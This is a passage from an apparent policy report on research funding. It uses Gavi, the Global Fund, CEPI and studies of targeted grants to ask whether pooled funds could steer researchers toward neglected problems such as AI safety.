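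The rules would also have to depend on how distant the goal is. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) shows mathematically that the best design for an early-stage product differs markedly from the best design for a late-stage one. For a distant goal, sharing the reward among several suppliers weakens the incentive to be first. Donors also need a specification that an independent committee can check. The pneumococcal AMC specified strains and packaging, but it would be difficult to write a specification for a proof that an AI system is not deceiving its operators.

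### How Gavi signals future demand

Gavi also influences developers at lower cost by announcing which vaccines it expects to buy. Every five years it reviews vaccines that are new, little used or still in development. According to Gavi's *Vaccine Investment Strategy*, the WHO first lists relevant products that could be licensed within several years. Gavi's staff then estimate the demand, cost and health benefit of each, with advice from outside experts. The board narrows the list in three votes over about 18 months.

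*Vaccine Investment Strategy 2024* (2024), the staff paper for the final vote in Gavi's latest round, warns that developers might abandon some vaccines if Gavi doesn't show interest early. The board therefore approves vaccines "in principle" before they are ready. This approval is not a contract, and the board reviews each vaccine again once it is licensed. Approving the entire 2024 list committed Gavi to only about $57 million for 2026 to 2030, none of it for buying vaccines against tuberculosis or group B streptococcus, a bacterium that kills newborns.

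The estimates for four of the vaccines show what the board had to compare. They cover 2026 to 2040 in the countries Gavi supports.

| Vaccine | Deaths prevented | Cost per DALY prevented | Decision in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 201,000–230,000 | $33–61 | Approved in principle |
| Group B streptococcus | 193,000–376,000 | $81–103 | Approved in principle |
| Shigella | 17,000–44,000 | $667–989 | Studies only |
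| Dengue | 388–447 | $896–1,800 | Approved in principle, if African data support it |

Gavi approved the two best investments, but it also approved dengue vaccines, which looked like a worse investment than vaccines against shigella, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea in children. Its programme committee doubted that countries would want to add a separate shigella vaccine to an already crowded schedule. For dengue, it pointed to growing outbreaks, and the estimate may be too low because there is little information from Africa. Two dengue vaccines were also already licensed, while no shigella vaccine was. The dengue decision may be another case of Gavi favouring a nearly finished product over one that needed its signal more.

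A group of donors that Norway represented opposed approval for dengue and group B streptococcus. The committee recorded the objection and sent both to the board, which approved them. A pooled fund can therefore spend a donor's money on priorities that the donor opposed.

Developers have reason to discount these signals. In 2018 Gavi's board approved six new vaccine programmes to start from 2021. In December 2020 it paused three of them (rabies, a dose of hepatitis B vaccine at birth, and booster shots for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough) to concentrate on routine vaccination and COVID-19. The boosters restarted in December 2023 and the other two in June 2024. The board did not pause cholera and meningitis vaccines, because they help stop outbreaks and extended programmes that Gavi already ran.

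### What Gavi protected when money fell

Gavi sought $11.9 billion for 2026 to 2030 but had to plan around $10 billion. In July 2025, Gavi (2025) announced that some vaccination programmes would slow down. The board still approved a stockpile of mpox vaccine and a vaccine that protects newborns against respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of pneumonia.

In December Gavi's board decided to give nearly 90% of its vaccine budget to countries, each of which would choose its own vaccines within a fixed sum. Health Policy Watch's *Gavi Cuts Staff and Support to WHO and UNICEF* lists the programmes that countries were to keep funding, including measles, polio, pneumococcus and rotavirus. Newer and less established vaccines have to compete for the remaining money. Gavi also cut its staff by about a third and its funding for the WHO and UNICEF by about 30%. According to allAfrica's *Kenya*,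 Gavi took $200 million from its outbreak stockpiles and halved a $200 million reserve for unexpected needs. But it also set up a separate $250 million fund for emergencies in fragile countries.

In both 2020 and 2025, Gavi protected its established programmes and postponed most new ones. This was probably right for children's health, since measles returns quickly when vaccination stops. For developers, it means that Gavi's demand is most likely to disappear for new vaccines. Country budgets may make demand even less certain, because developers now have to guess what dozens of health ministries will choose.

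The United States also tried to use its contribution to change which vaccines Gavi buys. According to Gavi's December minutes (Gavi, 2025), a board member said that the US would suspend funding unless Gavi changed its portfolio, and raised concerns about vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. The head of the programme committee replied that current evidence supports the preservative's safety. In July 2026, Gavi welcomed the US government's announcement that it intended to release $600 million approved by Congress for 2025 and 2026. Gavi still had a funding gap that month, and its board had authorised it to borrow up to €500 million against donors' pledges (Gavi, 2026).

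### The Global Fund's three diseases

The governments that founded the Global Fund settled most of its priorities by limiting it to AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. A country where more people die of strokes or in childbirth can't apply for money to prevent those deaths. It can ask for clinics, laboratories and supply systems that serve other patients too, but it has to justify them by how they help fight the three diseases.

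The Fund's board then divides the money between the diseases. For years it assigned 50% to HIV, 32% to malaria and 18% to tuberculosis, although tuberculosis now kills more people than either of the other two. For grants starting in 2023 to 2025, the board raised tuberculosis's share to 25%, but only for money above the first $12 billion. The Fund allocated about $13.1 billion to countries, so tuberculosis's overall share rose only to 18.6%. Donors' latest pledges, $11.34 billion, would leave nothing above the threshold if the same rule applied. Tying a neglected topic's gain to budget growth avoids a dispute with supporters of the established topics, but the gain is lost first when the budget shrinks.

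Countries write their own proposals to the Global Fund through committees of officials, health workers, charities and people living with the diseases, and independent experts review them. Until the early 2010s, countries competed for money in rounds, and the Fund cancelled the eleventh round in 2011 because it was short of money. It now tells each country in advance how much it can receive, using a formula based on disease burden and national income. A country may propose to move money between its eligible diseases, and it chooses methods, such as mosquito nets or treatment. Recipients therefore influence methods and local priorities, but not which diseases the Fund covers.

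Most government contributions to the Global Fund go into a common pool, and donors generally can't reserve them for a favoured country or disease. But France, for example, sets aside part of its contribution for technical assistance, and some private donors restrict their gifts. American law limits the US to a third of all contributions, but this affects the size of the pool, not how it is spent. CGIAR's donors moved their money into restricted channels when they could. The Global Fund gives its own donors fewer such channels, but this may work only because they agreed on the three diseases before they joined.

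The Fund pays for studies of how to deliver treatment but not for developing new drugs and vaccines. Its three diseases also receive the most funding in the G-FINDER survey of research spending. The survey began five years after the Fund did, so it can't show whether the Fund's purchases attracted the research or both resulted from the same political attention.

In 2025 the Fund cut $1.43 billion from grants already under way because donors might not pay all they had pledged. It asked countries to protect life-saving treatment first, which left prevention, training and data collection more exposed to cuts.

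### Whether HIV money displaced other health spending

Money for one disease can displace other spending if donors give less to other diseases or if governments that receive aid cut their own health budgets. Researchers have studied both effects, mostly using data from before 2011 that cover all aid rather than the Global Fund alone. Much of the HIV money came from PEPFAR, the United States' own programme, so the studies measure the effect of a popular cause more than the effect of pooling.

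In *Donor funding priorities for communicable disease control in the developing world* (2006), the political scientist Jeremy Shiffman compared aid from 42 donors with the burden of 20 infectious diseases between 1996 and 2003. Acute respiratory infections caused more than a quarter of the burden but received less than 3% of the aid, while HIV received far more than its share. The comparison couldn't show that HIV had taken money from anything else.

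*Has donor prioritization of HIV/AIDS displaced aid for other health issues?* (Shiffman, 2008) tracked rich countries' aid for HIV, population programmes, health systems and other infectious diseases from 1992 to 2005. HIV's share grew rapidly while aid for population programmes, such as family planning, stagnated. In several African countries, HIV aid approached or exceeded the entire national health budget. But total aid for health and population quadrupled, so some other topics also received more money. Shiffman concluded that HIV aid was probably displacing other aid, and that growth in total aid had lessened the effect.

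As with non-communicable diseases at the WHO, a field's share of funding can fall while the amount it receives rises. To show displacement, an analyst has to estimate what donors would have given without the HIV campaign, and Shiffman's study had no comparison group from which to make that estimate. The campaign may have drawn new money into health that would otherwise have gone to roads or stayed in donors' treasuries. Opponents of family planning in Washington at the time might also have held its budget down anyway.

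The best-known study of how health aid affects governments' own health spending is *Public financing of health in developing countries* (2010), by Chunling Lu and colleagues. Using data from 1995 to 2006, they found that governments spent between $0.43 and $1.14 less of their own money on health for each extra dollar of health aid they received. When the aid went to charities and other private groups instead, government spending tended to rise.

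Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid reanalysed the question in *Does development assistance for health really displace government health spending?* (2012). They found that the result was not robust once they dealt with a few extreme observations and poor data. Many governments had not reported their spending reliably, so researchers had filled gaps with estimates. Causation may also run the other way, with donors giving more to countries whose health budgets are already in trouble.

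Joseph Dieleman and Michael Hanlon estimated in *Measuring the displacement and replacement of government health expenditure* (2014) that an extra dollar of aid led governments to spend about 60 cents less, with a wide margin of error. When aid fell, governments did not on average make up the loss. If that is right, a temporary fund can leave a topic with less money than it had before the fund began.

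Some displacement by governments may be sensible. A finance minister who moves money from a well-funded HIV programme to schools is doing what a gap-filling fund would do. The studies provide no way to distinguish this from waste, and they cover health services rather than science.

### CEPI as the closest analogue

Donors created CEPI after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016. Scientists had developed a promising Ebola vaccine about a decade earlier, but nobody had paid for the trials needed to get it ready. CEPI was meant to take vaccines for other rare but dangerous diseases through early trials before an epidemic began. Like many AI safety funders, it pays for protection against events that may never happen.

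CEPI started from the WHO's list of dangerous diseases without good vaccines or treatments. Its scientific advisers considered how likely and how harmful an outbreak would be, and whether a vaccine looked feasible. In January 2017 it chose three viruses that people catch from animals: Lassa (mainly from rats), Nipah (mainly from bats) and the coronavirus MERS (from camels). It later added two diseases spread by mosquitoes, chikungunya and Rift Valley fever, in a call for proposals that the European Union's research programme helped to finance. CEPI also funded methods for quickly making vaccines against viruses nobody had yet identified.

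CEPI's early awards included up to $54.9 million for a Lassa vaccine, $43.6 million for Nipah, $36 million for MERS, $23.4 million for chikungunya and $12.5 million for Rift Valley fever. It made at least one other grant for each of these diseases. CEPI paid the awards in stages and could stop paying if a candidate failed.

| Disease | Vaccine trials in people before 2017 | Progress since |
|---|---|---|
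| Lassa | None | First trial in 2019, second-phase trial in 2024 |
| Nipah | None | First trial in 2020 |
| MERS | One early trial | More early trials, no licence |
| Rift Valley fever | Small trials of older vaccines | Early trials of new candidates |
| Chikungunya | Several, some in the second phase | First licence in 2023 |

Lassa and Nipah are the best evidence in this section that a pooled fund can start work on neglected problems. Both viruses had been known for decades without a vaccine reaching human trials, but within about three years of CEPI's founding, each had a vaccine in trials. CEPI paid for the first Lassa trial and helped to pay for the first Nipah trial. Ebola had also led governments to spend more on epidemic research in general, so some of this work might have happened without CEPI. A fairer test would compare the diseases CEPI chose with those on the WHO's list that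 CEPI passed over at first, such as Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever.

Chikungunya was the only one of the five diseases to get a licensed vaccine, and work on its vaccine was furthest along when CEPI began. The French company Valneva had started human trials before CEPI's award, and it could expect to sell the vaccine to travellers from rich countries. The US government also gave Valneva a voucher for faster review of a drug, and the company sold the voucher for $103 million, more than four times the maximum value of CEPI's first award. American regulators suspended the vaccine's licence in August 2025 after reports of serious side effects.

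Chikungunya also shows that when push and pull funders choose separately, a developer may reach the end of CEPI's funding and find that the main buyer for poor countries isn't interested. CEPI had paid to make the chikungunya vaccine available in poorer countries, but Gavi's board left the disease off its shortlist for the 2024 investment strategy. Gavi said it could reconsider if the need arose.

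#### What COVID-19 did to the portfolio

CEPI began funding COVID-19 vaccines in January 2020, within weeks of the first reported cases. Its earlier funding for work on MERS, a disease most donors had barely heard of, helped with this much larger threat. Oxford University had been developing a MERS vaccine with CEPI's support, and it used the same harmless carrier virus for its COVID-19 vaccine.

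The emergency also increased CEPI's spending. It committed up to $388 million to a single COVID-19 vaccine from Novavax, about seven times its award for the Lassa vaccine and equal to more than 80% of the $460 million CEPI had at its launch. Much of this was new money that donors gave for COVID-19, so it did not come directly out of the Lassa budget. But staff, laboratories and trial sites were harder to replace than money, and work on several of the older diseases slowed.

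Donors' interest then faded. After its main fundraising event in March 2022, CEPI had pledges of a little over $1.5 billion, less than half of what it sought for 2022 to 2026. Its plan for those years centres on being able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. CEPI now has to fund general methods and manufacturing networks from the same limited budget as its work on Lassa and Nipah. The general work may be the better investment, since the next pandemic could come from a virus that isn't on any priority list, but it makes the neglected diseases that CEPI was set up to address less central to the fund.

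### The pooled fund that TDR never got to run

Governments had considered a much broader pool before CEPI existed. In 2012 a WHO expert group proposed a binding treaty under which every country would spend at least 0.01% of its national income on research for the health needs of developing countries. Between 20% and 50% of that money would go into a common fund. The United States and several other rich countries resisted the treaty, and governments postponed the negotiations.

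They asked instead whether TDR, a tropical disease research programme hosted by the WHO, could manage a voluntary fund. TDR had trained scientists and run trials in poor countries since the 1970s. Its *Health Product Research and Development Fund* (2016) set out how a scientific committee would choose a balanced portfolio of drugs, vaccines and tests. TDR also built a model to estimate the portfolio's cost and how many products would succeed. Few governments offered money even for the small demonstration projects meant to prepare for the fund, and it never opened.

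CEPI launched with $460 million the following January. It could point to a recent epidemic, and it had a short list of diseases and founders who contributed their own money. Its vaccines could also protect people in donor countries. TDR's fund would have left the choice of diseases to a committee and mostly helped people outside donor countries. This would have given it more freedom to pursue neglected problems, but donors would have known less about what they were funding.

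## Whether researchers change topic when funding does

Gavi and CEPI deal largely with companies, which can hire specialists when they enter a new field. A fund that gives grants to academics has to persuade people who have spent years on one subject to switch to another, or wait for new researchers to train. Studies of ordinary research grants are the best evidence on how readily academics switch. Most of these studies compare targeted calls, in which the funder names the topic, with open calls, in which researchers propose their own. The funders are mostly national agencies, but applicants to an international pool would face the same choice of whether to switch.

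### The price of a small change of direction

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of health research, awards most of its grants through open calls. It also issues targeted calls, known as requests for applications, which set money aside for a single competition. NIH staff told the Harvard economist Kyle Myers that they use these to fund areas of science where the agency has no active grants. Thomas Insel, when he was director of its mental health institute, said one purpose was to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected". The calls are therefore a fair test of whether money can draw scientists to neglected topics.

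Politics also affects the choice of topics, because members of Congress name diseases in budget bills and those diseases often appear in later calls for research proposals, though usually as part of a broader subject. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, for example, Congress asked for research on the virus, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a call that covered many other pathogens.

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, paired each of about 140,000 scientists with the NIH's targeted calls for applications and recorded who applied. He compared scientists whose earlier papers were closer to a call with those whose papers were further from it, and calls offering more money with those offering less. He measured closeness with a National Library of Medicine text-matching method that scores two documents highly if they share many rare terms. Scientists applied in only about one of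 every 1,800 of the 20.2 million pairs.

Similarity to past work mattered much more than money. Myers estimated both effects after allowing for how much competition each scientist would expect. A call one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) closer to a scientist's past work raised the chance of an application by 17.5 in 10,000, compared with 4.1 in 10,000 for a call with one standard deviation more money. The effect of similarity was also concentrated among a few people, so most applicants were already working on something very like the topic of the call. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

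Myers also estimated that the NIH would have to offer about four times as much expected funding to make a scientist willing to take on a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work. Expected funding is the size of the award multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a funder could achieve part of this increase by making its awards easier to win.

One standard deviation is a small change. In Myers's example, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, and one standard deviation is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and next testing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. In his lecture slides *The Economics of Science* (2024), Myers puts the elasticity at about 0.1, so 10% more expected funding reduces the similarity between old and new work by about 1%.

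Award sizes also suggest that scientists don't switch topics easily. The NIH's targeted awards were about 9% larger in their first year than open awards in the same research area, and about 22% larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist. If switching were easy and inexpensive, scientists would enter the best-paying competitions until those awards were no more attractive than any others. Myers attributes the gap to the difficulty and expense of switching. A single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. Scientists also have to learn a new literature, and many prefer the work they know.

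These estimates come from biomedicine, at a time when targeted calls were a small part of the NIH's spending. A much larger programme might have to pay more to attract researchers whose work is further from its topic. AI safety researchers don't need animal laboratories, so some could probably switch topic for less money, although experiments on large models require computing power that can cost as much as laboratory equipment. Myers also found that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, whose additional output may have been worth more than the extra money spent.

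### What grant holders publish afterwards

Scientists who apply to a targeted call might carry on with their old work once they have the money. To find out whether they do, researchers have followed what grant holders publish before, during and after a grant.

Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, studied 10,475 British grant holders in physics, engineering and bioscience. They statistically matched holders of targeted grants with similar holders of open grants, grouped papers into topics by which ones cite each other, and measured how far each person's mix of topics changed. Researchers with targeted grants changed their focus more than their counterparts, but both groups tended to return toward their original interests when the money ended. Targeted grants did not make researchers' range of topics more diverse.

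Researchers may return less fully to their earlier topics after NIH grants. Myers describes the changes of topic as persistent in his slides. But in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (2023), Mancuso and Broström read his article as showing that winners' papers moved away from the call's topic again within a few years. Both descriptions could be right if the winners moved partway back.

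The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) in London found less change of topic in Norway and Switzerland. RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* compares lead researchers on targeted and open grants from the two countries' main research councils. It found no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger or more abrupt changes of topic. Researchers in both groups changed topic gradually and by similar amounts. Papers that credited a targeted grant did have a more distinctive focus, but the same researchers' other papers changed much less.

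*Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, by Brady, Traag and colleagues, describes more than 10,000 grants from 100 targeted programmes and more than 80,000 from 70 open ones, including grants from a third funder, the Novo Nordisk Foundation. They calculated how likely each lead researcher was to publish on a topic before and after the award, and used the changes among holders of open grants as a baseline, since fields also change without targeted money. In their early results, what researchers published aligned closely with targeted funding. That alignment could arise without anyone changing topic, because a funder can choose people who already work on the topic it wants studied.

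Science Business' *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape* took the findings as reason to doubt that targeted calls can have much effect on academia. RoRI draws a milder conclusion. It points out that funders call programmes with very different aims and designs "targeted", so an average across 100 of them may hide a few that worked. The analysis also left out patents, contracts and contacts with people outside universities, which some of the programmes were meant to encourage.

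### Rejected applicants who moved anyway

If the money itself causes people to change topic, winners should move toward a call's topic more than rejected applicants do. In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) found that winners did not. They compared the text of 21 targeted calls, which the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research ran between 2011 and 2018, with papers by each call's winners, by its rejected applicants, and by similar scientists in the same fields who had not applied.

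Successful and unsuccessful applicants both shifted their research toward the call's topic more than non-applicants did, and at about the same rate. Differences in how much they published afterwards did not explain the result. In the earlier version of the study, the lack of extra movement among winners was most striking for men and for junior researchers.

Mancuso and Broström suggest that writing an application can change what someone studies. Applicants read about the topic, develop ideas and find collaborators. If they are rejected, they may get money elsewhere or do a smaller version of the project. Mancuso and Broström cite an earlier study of 775 applicants to a Swiss programme for interdisciplinary research. After applying, the applicants published more and drew on a broader range of knowledge, whether or not they won.

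Alternatively, scientists may apply to calls on subjects they have already decided to pursue. The matched non-applicants had similar records but may have had different plans. Mancuso and Broström acknowledge that they cannot fully separate these explanations. If applying changes people's interests, a call influences many more researchers than it funds, but if applicants had already chosen the subject, the call and the money may have changed very little.

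A funder could test whether a call for proposals changes what researchers study by randomly choosing which of several equally deserving topics to announce. It could estimate how many researchers would have moved without a call by counting how many scientists working close to the unannounced topics moved into them anyway. Randomly choosing among applicants with nearly equal scores would be easier, but it would measure only the effect of winning a grant and would miss any effect the call had on everyone who applied.

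### Newcomers to energy research

The clearest evidence that funding changes what researchers study comes from American energy research. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compares the papers of scientists who won grants from the Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation with those of matched scientists. After the award, the winners' research became more similar to the grant's topic than the matched scientists' research did.

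The effect was largest for the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), an American agency that explicitly tries to attract scientists who are new to clean energy. General calls from the National Science Foundation's traditional divisions had a smaller effect. Popp and colleagues conclude that an agency can bring new researchers to a topic if it sets out to.

ARPA-E also differs from ordinary funders in other ways, such as the power it gives individual programme managers, so its recruitment policy may not fully explain its results. A chemist from another field can also shift their research further towards the topic of a battery grant than a scientist who already works on batteries. Part of ARPA-E's advantage could therefore come from choosing people with more room to change, though that may be the right policy for a fund that wants to bring more people into a neglected field. As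 in Sweden, matching cannot rule out that the winners were already more interested in energy than the scientists they were paired with.

### Projects that changed more than their papers

Applicants can also respond to a funder's priorities by describing their work differently. In *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research*, Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues (2023) looked for gaps between description and research in 26,510 European and American health projects. They compared projects from 2008 to 2014 with those from 2015 to 2021 and examined the resulting papers.

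Officials choose the topics for calls in the European Union's collaborative health programmes, and the EU rewrites its priorities about every seven years. During this period it wanted more research to reach patients and health services. For comparison, Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues used life science grants from the European Research Council, which sets no topics, and three kinds of NIH grant for large or collaborative projects, most of which researchers had proposed themselves. They trained software to sort the projects into five types: basic biomedical research, treatment, diagnosis and screening, risk factors in the population, and health policy and management.

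Project descriptions in the EU's collaborative programmes shifted markedly toward diagnosis, population health and health systems. European Research Council grants and two of the three types of NIH grant changed less and stayed mostly basic research. But the papers from the EU's collaborative projects changed only moderately, and basic biomedical research remained central to them.

Some applicants probably described familiar laboratory work in the terms of the call, but there are more innocent explanations too. Basic laboratories may publish more papers per project than a team that reorganises a clinic, and projects often change after they start. Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues also compared whole programmes, so different scientists may have won the later grants without anyone changing topic. A pooled fund should therefore check the papers its grants produce as well as the grants' titles.

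### Why the results differ

| Study | Sample | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myers | About 140,000 US biomedical scientists | Scientists nearer to or further from each call | Whether they applied | Similarity outweighed money |
| Madsen and Nielsen | 10,475 British grant holders | Targeted and open grants | Topics of their papers | Larger shift under targeted grants, then a return |
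| RoRI | Lead researchers in Norway and Switzerland | Targeted and open grants | All their papers, and those crediting the grant | No clear extra shift overall |
| Mancuso and Broström | Applicants to 21 Swedish calls | Winners, rejected applicants and non-applicants | Similarity of papers to the call | Winners and rejected applicants moved alike |
| Popp and colleagues | US energy grant winners | Matched scientists | Similarity of papers to the grant topic | Winners moved more, most of all under ARPA-E |
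| Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues | 26,510 EU and US health projects | Two periods and several types of programme | Project descriptions and resulting papers | Descriptions changed more than papers |

The findings differ partly because the researchers counted different papers. Suppose a scientist publishes ten papers during a grant. Three credit the grant and are on its topic, but one of the ten would have been on that topic without the grant. Looking only at the credited papers would suggest a complete change of subject, even though the grant added just two papers on the topic and seven are still on other things. RoRI found this pattern when it looked at both the credited papers and scientists' whole output. Credited papers are useful for checking that a grant paid for what it was supposed to, but judging whether a scientist changed direction requires looking at all of their papers.

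The comparisons also measure different effects. Mancuso and Broström tested the effect of the award by comparing winners with rejected applicants, since both groups had read the call and written a proposal. Their comparison of applicants with non-applicants includes the effect of the call, but also any interest that led people to apply. The energy study's comparison with matched scientists has a similar uncertainty.

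The British and RoRI studies compare scientists with targeted grants to scientists with open grants, so they measure only the added effect of naming a topic. Open grants can also pay for a change of direction, and many scientists use them that way. If both kinds of grant move people equally far, the studies will find no difference even though each kind had an effect. Measuring how far each person moved would also miss differences in where they went. Targeted grants could draw 20 people to the same neglected topic while open grants send 20 others to 20 different topics.

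These distinctions don't resolve the conflict between the British findings and those from Norway and Switzerland, because the studies made much the same comparisons. But they covered different programmes, subjects and years, and defined topics differently. The extra shift in Britain also seems to have been modest, and a modest effect can easily fail to show up in a study of different programmes.

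### What it might cost to move 50 researchers

Suppose that a fund wants 50 researchers to spend three years on a neglected topic. The example rests on these assumptions:

- An ordinary grant is $300,000 over three years. This is the median at the American universities in a survey by Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*.
- The topic is one standard deviation further from the researchers' past work than their usual next project. The fund pays the price that Myers estimated for the NIH entirely through larger grants, so each grant is four times the ordinary size, or $1.2 million.
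- Without the grants, 40% of the researchers would have moved to the topic anyway. This figure is invented.
- After three years, 60% of those who moved return to their old subject, whether or not the grant was their reason for moving. This figure is invented too.

The 50 grants cost $60 million. Twenty of the researchers would have worked on the topic anyway, so the fund caused 30 to switch. Over three years, those 30 provide 90 additional years of research on the topic, at about $670,000 for each additional year. Eighteen of them then return to their old subject, leaving 12 who stay because of the fund, at $5 million for each lasting change.

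The result is very sensitive to the two invented figures.

| Would have moved anyway | Return after the grant | Moved by the fund | Still on the topic because of the fund | Cost per lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 40 | 20 | $3 million |
| 40% | 60% | 30 | 12 | $5 million |
| 80% | 80% | 10 | 2 | $30 million |

If ordinary grants of $300,000 were enough, every cost in the last column would fall by three-quarters. A fund could try to make grants of that size work by choosing people whose research is already close to the topic. But those people are the most likely to have taken it up without the fund's help, so the cheaper grants may also have less effect.

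The calculation leaves out rejected applicants. If another 150 people applied without success, and writing their proposals drew 10% of them into the topic, the topic would gain 15 researchers whom the fund never paid. The calculation also omits what the first 20 researchers could do with a larger budget.

How much it matters that researchers return to their old topics depends on the problem. A vaccine programme may need the same specialists for decades. In AI safety, a problem that matters for today's models may be solved or out of date in three years, and then the fund's backers would want researchers to move on. In that case, the 90 years of extra research are a better measure of success than the 12 people who stay.

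### What makes a move cheaper or more lasting

Recruiting newcomers has the best direct evidence, from ARPA-E. Some of the obstacles newcomers face are social. Myers cites work showing that when an eminent scientist dies unexpectedly, researchers from neighbouring fields enter the subject, apparently because a gatekeeper has gone. Gautheron (2023) found that the effort of learning a new subject influenced how high-energy physicists changed topics. Physicists with more diverse professional connections changed topics more, while those in more powerful positions tended to stay with theirs. Connections mattered most for moves between distant areas. A fund that recruits only the leading figures of established fields may therefore choose the people least inclined to move.

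Students should have less to lose than professors by choosing a neglected topic, because they have no specialised laboratory and little reputation in another subject. Most of these studies would miss any resulting difference in how students respond to funding, because they compare researchers' new papers with their old ones and students have hardly any old ones. There is some evidence that early choices last. A literature review by Alnor (2026), in *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, includes a study in which sociologists who kept publishing on topics similar to their dissertation were more likely to supervise students later. A fund that pays for doctorates may therefore influence a second generation too, though the first results will take years. Mancuso and Broström note the risk that a student who depends entirely on a supervisor's grant may be tied to a narrowly defined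 project.

Longer grants delay researchers' return to their old subjects and give them time to build a reputation in the new one. They seem to have less influence on what researchers choose to do. Myers and Tham offered American professors an imaginary grant of random size and length and asked how it would change their work. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Larger grants encouraged professors to expand existing projects, while smaller ones encouraged work further from what they already did. Changing the size or length of a grant by a realistic 15–30% altered the chance that a professor would choose any given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design affects who applies more than what the winners do.

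Their survey concerned hypothetical money, and professors may not predict their own behaviour well. A study of real grants found that biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder whose grants are larger, longer and less restrictive than the NIH's, were more likely to change direction than NIH-funded scientists. They also published more high-impact papers and more low-impact ones. Myers and Tham point out that it is hard to tell which feature of the grants caused these differences. The institute's scientists were also free to choose their own topics, so if a fund copied its grants, many researchers might change topic but few might move to the neglected one.

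Shared data, equipment or computing could make it easier for everyone to change topic, including people who never win a grant, though the evidence for this is indirect. Expensive equipment is part of the switching cost that Myers describes, and a facility that many groups can use would spread that expense among them. Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical scientists for *Why researchers change direction* and found that a lack of chemical reagents and research capacity could keep people from changing direction, particularly in research on diseases common in poor countries. Collaborators who shared data and expertise made changing direction easier.

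Coburn's interviewees also said that their research often changed direction between the grant and publication, because of accidents, failed experiments or an employer's demands. Some malaria researchers, for instance, had to work on COVID-19. One scientist compared some funders to trains, which can reach only a set destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore. A fund that holds researchers to their original topic may keep them on a project that no longer makes sense, but if it allows any change, they may drift back to familiar subjects. One compromise is to let researchers change their methods freely but ask them to justify switching to a different problem.

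### The penalty for leaving a speciality

Researchers who take up a new subject may do less influential work there. Hill, Yin and colleagues studied millions of papers and patents and found that the impact of new work fell steeply as researchers moved further from their previous work. They found this decline, which they call the "pivot penalty", in almost every area of science. It persisted even among researchers who turned to COVID-19, despite the topic's obvious importance and the enormous demand for results.

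Alnor reached a similar conclusion by studying teams. In nearly a million biomedical papers, teams with more experience of a paper's topic were more likely to produce a paper among the most cited 5%. Experience was a better predictor than how narrowly the team had specialised, so being new to a topic was more of a handicap than having worked in other fields. If inexperience is the cause, targeted money could lower the impact of research by drawing people to topics they know little about. Mancuso and Broström describe a French study that fits this concern. Research funded through a national agency's open calls received more citations than research funded through its targeted calls, although winners of targeted grants gained a broader range of co-authors.

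Other studies in Alnor's review had mixed results. Physicists who made larger changes of direction over their careers had larger gains in citations. In biomedicine, the most successful pattern was to concentrate on a few topics for about three years and then change. Another study found that generalist mathematicians did better than specialists until the collapse of the Soviet Union suddenly made a large body of new work available, after which specialists did better. If the same holds for other fast-moving fields, AI safety may be especially hard for outside researchers who work on it part-time. Much of this evidence is correlational, and researchers who are already struggling may be more likely to change subject.

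Citations are also a poor measure of the value of work on a neglected problem, because few people work on it and could cite it. A paper that 20 specialists use may do more good than one that 200 people cite in a crowded field. The penalty is still a reason to worry about short grants. If researchers leave a topic after three years, the fund has paid for their training and lost most of the benefit. The fund could reduce this loss by placing newcomers in teams with people who know the subject, but the more neglected the problem, the fewer such people there are.

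## Whether shared decisions favour established priorities

Scientists who are ready to work on a neglected problem still have to persuade a funder. If several funders put their money into one pool, applicants have fewer proposals to write, but they may also have fewer chances of finding a supporter. The argument that a pooled fund would entrench established priorities has three premises:

1. A pool replaces several independent decisions with one.
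2. Its members have to agree broadly before it funds anything.
3. Unusual proposals divide the people who judge them.

If all three are true, a pool will fund fewer unusual proposals than its members would have funded separately. The same can happen with topics, since a joint list is unlikely to include a subject that one donor considers urgent and four consider hopeless.

Most of the evidence, however, is about original proposals, so it is only indirect evidence about neglected problems. An original proposal may address a problem that many researchers already study, and a trial of a snakebite treatment may apply standard methods to a neglected disease.

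### One approval or several

The economics paper *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares ways of organising people who all want to choose good projects but sometimes misjudge them. An organisation accepts more bad projects if one person's approval is enough, and rejects more good ones if everyone has to approve. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the model to committees that require any fixed number of approvals.

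Suppose that each of five funders would accept an unorthodox but good proposal with probability 0.2. If they decide separately, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If they form a committee that decides by majority, the proposal needs at least three approvals. There are ten ways to choose three members out of five, so the chance that exactly three approve is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 5.1%. Adding the chances of four or five approvals brings the total to about 6%.

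The committee also funds fewer bad proposals. If each funder has a 5% chance of accepting a bad proposal, there is a 23% chance that at least one of five separate funders accepts it, but only a 0.1% chance that a majority does. The table applies these chances to 100 unorthodox proposals, 20 good and 80 bad.

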